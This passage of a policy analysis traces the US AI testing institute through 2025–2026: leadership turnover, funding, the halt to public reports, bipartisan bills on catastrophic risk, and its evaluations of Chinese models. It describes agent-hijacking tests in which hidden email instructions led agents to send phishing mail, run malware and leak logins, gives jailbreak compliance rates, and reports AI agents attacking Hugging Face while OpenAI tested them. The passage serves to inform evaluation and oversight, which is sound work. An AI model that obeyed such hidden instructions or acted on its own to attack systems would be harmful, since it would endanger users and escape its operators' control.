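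By 5 May 2026, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is a large number for a small office, given that NSM-25 had asked it to test at least two frontier models by April 2025. However, NIST did not break the total down by risk, so it is unclear how much of the work concerned biological or chemical weapons. NIST also counted tests before and after release together, and a quick check could count the same as a month of work. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* described the tests as covering dangerous capabilities that included offensive hacking and help with developing weapons.

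Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website with details of the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer. There is no sign that it canceled the agreements.

### Ties to the security agencies

Under NSM-25, the institute did unclassified testing while agencies that handle secrets did the classified work. The agreements of May 2026 departed from this division by supporting tests in classified settings. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, where the institute convenes experts from several agencies to work on AI and national security.

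If an agency knows a great deal about weapons but has no relationship with a company such as xAI, this is a practical way to reach the company's models. The Energy Department needs this help less than most agencies. It funds classified AI research and runs three of the world's fastest supercomputers, and its national laboratories have their own partnerships with leading AI companies, according to the House Science Committee.

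The Action Plan also recommended that the institute work with defense and intelligence agencies on two projects outside model testing. One was to work with the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and White House staff to collect intelligence on foreign AI projects that matter for national security. The other was to work with the Defense Department and others on technical standards for data centers secure enough to withstand attacks by foreign governments. These are only recommendations, so the taskforce is stronger evidence that the institute works with such agencies.

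Such ties probably made the institute more useful to the administration, and so safer in 2025. Through them, the security agencies were also learning how to test frontier models, which would make it easier for them to do the job without the institute.

### Staff and money

Transformer reported that many people consider the institute's technical staff some of the best in Washington, and named Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. He was the institute's head of AI safety in July 2026, more than a year after Lutnick removed "safety" from its name.

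Its leadership was much less stable. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer said people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, also took over as acting head of the institute. The department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

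That August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. The evidence that Burns was ousted is much stronger. The department confirmed that Fall resigned, and nothing in Axios's account contradicts that.

Other people had left too, according to a November Associated Press story that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The British institute has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer.

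Money was also short. The table shows the institute's funding in 2026 and two proposals to raise it, as Transformer described them.

| Source of money | Amount | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular funding from Congress | $10 million a year | In place |
| Loan from the Technology Modernization Fund | $10 million, split across two years | In place |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | A House committee had considered and amended it |
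| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Discussion draft, not yet introduced |

Including half of the loan, the institute had about $15 million for the year. Transformer put British funding at almost six times that amount. The Associated Press counted only the institute's regular $10 million and put British funding at about eight times as much. The comparisons imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million.

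Supporters in Congress tried to get closer to the larger sum in June 2026, but a House rule bars a bill from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The institute's ceiling was $20 million.

Small budgets limit what testers can find, as the American and British institutes warned in 2024. Models can now work on their own for much longer, which makes thorough tests more expensive.

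### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. Trump's order, issued a week earlier, had set up a voluntary cyber review of new models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the Journal's story, named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The institute would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies.

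The Journal relied on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that "numerous agencies" were contributing to Trump's AI agenda, which neither confirms nor denies the report. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". He cited the Journal, so his letter isn't independent confirmation. The Associated Press provides better support, because it reported as fact in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. The halt is therefore well supported, but the account of who ordered it depends on the Journal's unnamed sources.

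The halt also had at least one exception. In July, NIST's website carried a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by the institute and its British counterpart. Khanna quoted its finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. He also complained that, according to press reports, the institute no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a subject assigned to it in the Action Plan. Other parts of NIST continued their public work on measuring AI. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency had launched a service to grade models' performance in selected areas.

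Budd did not object to a larger role for the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main signals-intelligence and code-breaking agency, but he wanted it to work alongside the institute. He argued that publishing the findings helps other researchers build on the work and helps businesses avoid unsafe foreign models, such as the DeepSeek models the institute had assessed.

Publication also lets outsiders judge the tests. Readers of the 2024 report, for example, could discount its biology scores because they could see what the questions covered. Without such reports, the public has to trust that the institute tests for the right things and does it well. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous. But testers can hold back the sensitive results and publish the rest, as the British team did in 2024.

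### Authority moves to the White House and the NSA

The halt was part of a wider contest over who would test AI for the government. On 5 May, the day NIST announced the three new agreements, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House cyber office was working on a rival plan that would require the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

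Trump's June order instead gave the job of building classified tests of models' cyber abilities to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical infrastructure. It did not put the institute in charge either. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The Commerce Department is only consulted on the design of the tests, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. Some officials believed the order assigned a new group to do what the institute was already doing, people familiar with the matter told the Journal.

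The Brennan Center doubted that the new group was ready. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials since Trump took office. The Treasury knows about threats to banks but, in the center's view, lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks across the government. Trump's choice therefore looks more like a shift of trust toward security and economic officials than a search for the best testers.

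Three days after signing the order, Trump rescinded NSM-25, the memorandum that one of Biden's officials had called the institute's charter. The following week, on 12 June, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Transformer, the institute seems to have tested at least one of them just days earlier, but its work appears to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributed the outcome to a struggle among people with influence over the president, including David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The institute was also only marginally involved when officials delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

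The companies' own safety documents provide further evidence of this. OpenAI and Anthropic both have testing agreements with the American institute, but their documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American one. This may understate the American contribution, since companies choose what to put in these documents and some findings may be classified.

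In October, the White House was planning to transfer three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

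A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the same two men to help manage the institute about six months earlier. That would have been around April, the month the White House removed Burns and well before the June order. The institute was therefore already losing independence when it announced its new agreements in May.

By November, officials at the institute had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings on cybersecurity or bioweapons to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped instead for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Either is possible, but with publication halted,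 outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had changed a finding.

The institute still has a role in the new system for testing models before release, according to Reuters, and Transformer had earlier noted reports that this role would be "crucial". The public cannot check this. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it a month later. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

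### A third name

By 12 October 2026, the institute's name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST made the same change elsewhere, retitling its old web page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017).

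In 2025, Lutnick removed "Safety" from the institute's name to show that he wanted a different kind of institute. The 2026 name, by contrast, came with a rule about vocabulary for the whole executive branch, so it is almost no evidence of what officials wanted from this office.

### Whether the new label protected the work

The institute may have survived because it was small, technical and obscure, and could drop a word its new bosses disliked from its name without changing much else. This explanation gets some support from NIST's consortium of outside researchers, where work on misinformation became acceptable once NIST had recast it as a problem for intelligence analysts. Labels clearly affected what officials would tolerate. The new name may also have helped the administration see the institute as its own. SC Media dated the testing work with OpenAI and Anthropic to early in the Trump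 administration, although both companies had signed up under Biden.

But the administration may simply have wanted the tests, and the institute would then have survived under almost any name that left out "safety". The events of 2025 fit both explanations. Those of 2026 suggest that the institute's obscurity had protected it more than its name had. Lutnick had chosen the name and written the job description, and the institute's agreements had been redrawn to match, but none of this saved Burns or kept the reports public. By then, models that could find serious flaws in software had made testing valuable to the Treasury, the NSA and the White House, and a small office at a standards agency was poorly placed to keep control of it.

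The testers kept most of their work, so the opposite view, that by late 2026 little was left except a label, goes too far. Two people familiar with the institute told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had since Biden's time. The assessment of Kimi K3 that month supports their account, at least for cyber risks. Transformer itself judged that the institute was not under threat, but said it "has been sidelined". That judgment fits the evidence better than either extreme, because the testers did lose control over their results and their leadership.

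A law would protect the institute better than a new name, since any later Commerce Secretary can change the name again. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the institute's current job into law and raise its budget to the $20 million ceiling. Bullock, who had praised the Action Plan's testing section a year earlier, told Transformer that if the act passed, the institute could do much the same work as now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

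## Bipartisan support for weapons and cyber testing

One explanation for why the tests survived the change of president is that both parties wanted them. The argument has three steps:

1. Republicans and Democrats agree that the federal government must protect the country from weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.
2. Testing AI models for these dangers helps the government do so.
3. A new administration that accepts both points will keep the tests, even while it drops policies that only the other party likes.

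Bills in Congress are the best evidence of bipartisan support for testing, because their sponsors had to write down which risks worried them and what they wanted the government to do. Between 2024 and 2026, Republicans and Democrats repeatedly agreed that advanced AI could be dangerous enough to need federal oversight. They agreed much less on what a testing program should look like, and Congress had not passed one into law by the end of September 2026.

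### The Romney proposal of 2024

In April 2024, nine months before Trump returned to office, four senators proposed federal oversight of the most advanced AI models. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine. They limited the proposal to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Reed's office described it as the first framework in Congress to deal only with extreme risks. Reed also mentioned "ethical issues" in his own statement, but the senators left those out of the proposal.

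Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined the group when it turned the proposal into a bill. The five senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on 19 December, about six weeks after Trump won the election. They wanted the Commerce Department to set up an AI Safety Review Office to oversee CBRN and cyber risks. The bill also uses these risks to define red-teaming, and the department would have based any proposed changes to the definition of a covered model on them. The office's staff would have needed expertise in biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics as well as AI.

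Maggie Hassan's office explained the review in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The proposed oversight office would write a "take-home test" for developers to run on their own models before release. Its head would then have 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a presumption of approval. The senators compared this to the way a government committee reviews foreign investments for security risks. A presumption of approval implies that the office could sometimes refuse, so two Republicans were sponsoring a bill stricter than Biden's order, which gave the government no power to stop a release.

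The bill's sponsors based much of their case on warnings from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. They also cited a Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2023, where witnesses said that advanced models could contribute to extreme security threats and that the government might lack the authority to respond.

AIP's tracking page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists no action on the bill after its introduction. That is weak evidence of opposition, because the session of Congress ended two weeks later and Romney retired. He had presented the bill as a starting point for Congress and "the incoming administration". The bill is also weak evidence about the views of Trump's party as a whole, because only two Republican senators signed on to it, and one of them, Romney, was among Trump's best-known critics in the party.

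### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is much closer to Trump's wing of the party. On 29 September 2025, eight months after the revocation, he and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would make testing compulsory.

The bill covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold Biden had used as a stopgap and Romney's group had adopted. The developer of such a system would have to take part in a testing program at the Energy Department and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights. Anyone who released a covered system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would offer classified tests, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and report the results to the company.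 Within about a year, the department would recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight.

The bill includes penalties, but a company that took part in testing and supplied what the department asked for could still release a model that had done badly. Hawley and Blumenthal mainly wanted to give Congress information before it decided what to regulate.

Their list of risks is a problem for the idea that Republicans support only weapons and cyber testing. The program would collect data on how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which the senators defined to include:

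- loss of control;
- weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group;
- threats to critical infrastructure;
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets;
- scheming, meaning that a system deceives the people who design or operate it.

Chemical and biological weapons fall under weaponization but are not listed in the bill by name. In a statement from Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley gave civil liberties and labor protections the same weight as national security. Blumenthal mentioned threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties.

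Hawley, a prominent Republican, wanted the government to test for some present harms too, including harms to civil liberties and jobs. So at least one Republican would have accepted a broader list than the administration's. Hawley still stopped short of Biden's agenda, since he did not mention discrimination.

Democrats have also proposed evaluations before release, in the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed it among proposed laws that would make such evaluations mandatory. Neither that bill nor Hawley's had passed by then, so their failure to pass does not by itself show that Congress treated security risks differently from civil-rights risks.

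### The Great American AI Act and the state laws

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the broadest bipartisan text, a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Two more members from each party joined them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Members circulate discussion drafts to get comments before they introduce a bill.

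The draft requires developers to manage "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of three ways:

- It gives help with developing or releasing a CBRN weapon that is not publicly available.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
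- It evades the control of its developer or a user.

These are close to the three capabilities in Biden's 2023 definition of a dangerous model, including loss of control, but the draft is narrower on cyberattacks. Biden's order covered models that could enable powerful attacks, whoever directed them. Under the draft, an attack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the definition may not cover a model that a criminal closely directs through a break-in. Misuse evaluations mostly test whether a model can provide that kind of help.

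In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock noted that some of the draft's transparency provisions come almost word for word from SB 53, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 uses the same thresholds as the draft, 50 people and $1 billion, and the same three kinds of conduct. On weapons, it refers to "expert-level assistance".

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's. Bullock described the transparency provisions of the New York and California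 laws and a later Illinois law as substantially identical.

Weapons and cyber risks therefore stayed in American law while federal policy was changing. But Democrats control all three state governments, so these laws don't show that Republicans supported covering those risks. Obernolte's adoption of California's approach is better evidence of Republican support. In 2025 he backed a moratorium that would have blocked most state AI laws and put almost nothing in their place. A year later he was sponsoring federal rules on the same catastrophic risks.

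In return, he got a provision in the draft that would override state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years. Trahan got reporting requirements, regular audits by licensed private companies, and a permanent legal basis for the testing institute, which would move out of NIST and gain the power to write rules. Bullock called this a compromise "in the truest sense of the phrase, which means that everyone hates it". He thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but opposed passing it as written because it would displace too many state laws.

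The draft would direct the institute to evaluate American and foreign AI systems and to examine safeguards against the use of AI to develop CBRN threats. The main compulsory check on companies, though, would be the private audit. The draft would put the government's testing into law without requiring every developer to submit to it, which is much less than Hawley and Blumenthal wanted.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan put the oversight provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill has five original cosponsors, and its requirements, which vary with a developer's size, include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

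### Industry, advocates and the public

Outside Congress, the institute had supporters who rarely agree about regulation. In October 2024, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, organized a joint letter asking Congress to write the institute into law. AI companies could support the institute at little risk because its tests were voluntary.

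When Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, Brad Carson, the nonprofit's president, said the survival of the institute's core mission reflected "bipartisan support from lawmakers, industry groups, and the public", as quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The nonprofit added that Trump's proposed budget would maintain funding for AI research.

Carson had lobbied for the institute and had an interest in describing its survival as a shared success. He did not name any lawmaker or company that changed Lutnick's mind. His statement is good evidence that the institute had supporters, but not that they saved it.

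Public opinion is even harder to connect to the decision. In a 2025 Gallup poll, large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. The question combined several risks, so the answers cannot explain why the administration kept one kind of test and dropped another. That would require separate questions about biological weapons, hacking and discrimination, and answers in which Republicans differed from Democrats mainly on discrimination.

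### The push for a law in September 2026

Support for legislation rose sharply after two events in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill, then almost a year old. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley also planned a subcommittee investigation of OpenAI's part in the attack and sent the company 16 questions about it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

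In the House, three Republicans and seven Democrats signed a letter on 16 September that called the incidents "warning shots" and asked leaders to advance bills on AI oversight and security. They singled out dangers to critical infrastructure and the financial system, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office. The same day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to the Senate to call for mandatory, independent audits of AI models and government safety standards. The coalition included Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

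The bill with the best prospects was still under negotiation in the Senate. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was working on it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far it should go.

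One idea under discussion was a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would make companies answerable to the government for their precautions, but it is not the same as having the government test their models.

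The talks had stopped by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold that there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that his committee could not take it up before the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In October, the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, published her own principles for an AI law, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

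| Proposal | Main sponsors | Risks named | Who would check the models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Romney and Moran (R), Reed and Hassan (D), King (independent) | CBRN and cyber only | Developers, using a test from a new Commerce Department office that reviews their safeguards | No action after introduction |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Loss of control, weaponization, infrastructure, civil liberties, labor markets, scheming | Energy Department | Sponsors still seeking a vote in September 2026 |
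| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | CBRN, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | Private auditors, with evaluations by the institute | Discussion draft; oversight provisions became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte and Franklin (R), Trahan (D) | Catastrophic risks | Independent auditors | No House floor vote by 17 September 2026 |
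| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Harm from AI tools | Commerce Secretary might request proof of precautions | Stalled before introduction |

### Enough support to survive, too little to legislate

The people who blocked these bills mainly objected to regulation, and few argued that AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks were harmless. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and he indicated that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess lasting past the election, Solender reported. Trump went further, calling the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and attacking industry leaders who asked for regulation. David Sacks had objected even to a draft of the June 2026 order, which set up only a voluntary review. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September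 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

This weakens the second step of the argument. Someone who agrees that the government must prevent a biological attack can still prefer other means, such as screening DNA orders or controlling exports. Republicans who accept testing may accept it only while it is voluntary, and some Democrats object to keeping it voluntary. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia complained that the June order still let companies release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. In its July paper, the Congressional Research Service left Congress to decide whether testing should remain voluntary.

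Keeping a voluntary program takes far less support than making it compulsory. To pass a law, sponsors need floor time from the Speaker of the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. To keep the institute open in 2025, its supporters only needed Lutnick not to close it. Most Republicans could accept the tests without supporting any of the bills.

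The Republican sponsors also wanted different things. Romney was worried about terrorists and hostile states, Hawley distrusted large technology companies, and Obernolte wanted one set of national rules to replace many state ones. All three had reasons to want the government to understand dangerous models, but Obernolte might have seen a law that satisfied Hawley as a burden on the industry. This helps explain how testing could have supporters in several parts of the party and still fail in Congress.

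Bipartisan support did not fully protect even the institute's existing work. Complaints from Budd, a Republican, and Khanna, a Democrat, did not get its public reports restored in 2026, and Congress kept the institute's budget small.

The sponsors also did not agree that the institute should do the testing. Romney's group wanted a new office at the Commerce Department, with the institute in a supporting role, and Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department. Only the Obernolte-Trahan draft would have made the institute permanent. Members of Congress could therefore support testing models and still accept taking the work away from the institute, as the White House began to do in 2026.

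## Foreign adversaries as a reason to test

The second explanation for why the tests survived is that they became acceptable once the institute had a rival state's technology to study as well as American products. A politician who opposes new burdens on American AI companies can still want the government to examine Chinese ones. Lutnick added adversaries' systems to the institute's job in June 2025, and after that, officials could present its testers as part of the competition with China.

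Some members of Congress had already singled out the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model anyone could download. In April 2025, the House China Select Committee (2025) called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security. It alleged that the company's app sends data to China, that its model covertly censors information, and that the company appeared to have built the model with stolen American technology.

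### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of the DeepSeek models R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the testers ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models rather than using the company's online service.

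The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in cyber and software work and small on some tests of general knowledge. The table shows the percentage of tasks the same models solved, according to scores CAISI published in December 2025.

| Benchmark | Best American score | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
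| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

The institute also tested how well the models resisted two kinds of attack. In agent hijacking, an attacker targets an agent's user by hiding instructions for the agent in something it reads while it works, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

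Jailbreaking is different because the user is the attacker. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), first published by Just Security, reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request the institute made for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds.

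The testers asked politically sensitive questions and counted how often each model repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones, though the rates were low. Ticong reported that DeepSeek's V3.1 matched party talking points in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for American models.

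Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported two other findings: downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar results.

The institute concluded that the weak security and the censorship "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. Lutnick was much less cautious, saying that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

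### Later evaluations and changes in method

By September 2026, the institute had published at least five more evaluations of Chinese models. All the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights.

| Published | Model and developer | Subjects in the published results | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | Capability, political content, adoption | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
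| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | About eight months behind the best American models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, Z.ai | Capability, hijacking, cyber and biology safeguards | Cyber skills similar to those of an American model from February 2026 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | Cyber only | Ahead of GLM-5.2, well behind the best American models |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3, Z.ai | Cyber | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

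The biggest change in method came with the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Earlier evaluations scored each benchmark separately, but CAISI (2026) combined the results into one number per model using item response theory, a technique from educational testing. Models take the place of students, and tasks take the place of exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, so a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

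The institute estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities to make them easier to read. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Those scores imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. An official who wants to know how soon a dangerous ability will become widely available can use a lag in months more easily than a list of scores.

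The single number also doesn't show how much the gap between the models varied by task. V4 Pro solved 97% of one set of mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but an estimated 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

The institute also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose, V4 Pro was only about two months behind.

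CAISI's published work on Chinese models came closer to the misuse evaluations of 2024 with its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests that had a clearly malicious purpose, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked for working exploits without stating a malicious purpose, so an attacker could get help by leaving out the motive.

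GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. This shows that its safeguards were weaker, but not how much it would help someone make a weapon, because the testers did not score whether the answers were correct.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute, now the AI Security Institute, covered only cyber. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model's ability to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete all 32 steps of the attack. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, GLM-5.2 averaged 11, and the most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize actions that would set off alarms,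 so the testers concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it initial access.

The institute later stopped publishing results on political content. The Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation still included them, and the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. (These figures aren't comparable with DeepSeek's because the institute had expanded its set of questions.) The three assessments published from May to July 2026 contain no such test. The first came out a month before officials reportedly halted public reports, so the halt can't fully explain the omission.

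### Objections to the comparisons

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who develops AI models, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare and pointed out that the 2025 report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models. That is a fair objection to citing the report as proof of spying, but the lack of evidence doesn't clear the company. The testers ran the models on machines they chose, so they could not have seen what DeepSeek's app does with users' data, and the House committee's allegation remained untested.

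DeepSeek's standing also depends on which American model it is compared with. Lutnick said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", which is true of its cyber scores against GPT-5. But V3.1 scored higher than gpt-oss, the only American model in the comparison that anyone can download, on six of the eight benchmarks in the table above, and lower only on the two cyber benchmarks.

The safeguard tests have a similar problem, because they compare open models with closed ones as well as Chinese models with American ones. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can use filters to catch dangerous requests, but someone who downloads a model can run it without them. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, the institute left these filters on for the American models, which were all closed, and added none to the Chinese ones. Some of the gap may therefore come from publishing the weights, which American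 companies sometimes do too.
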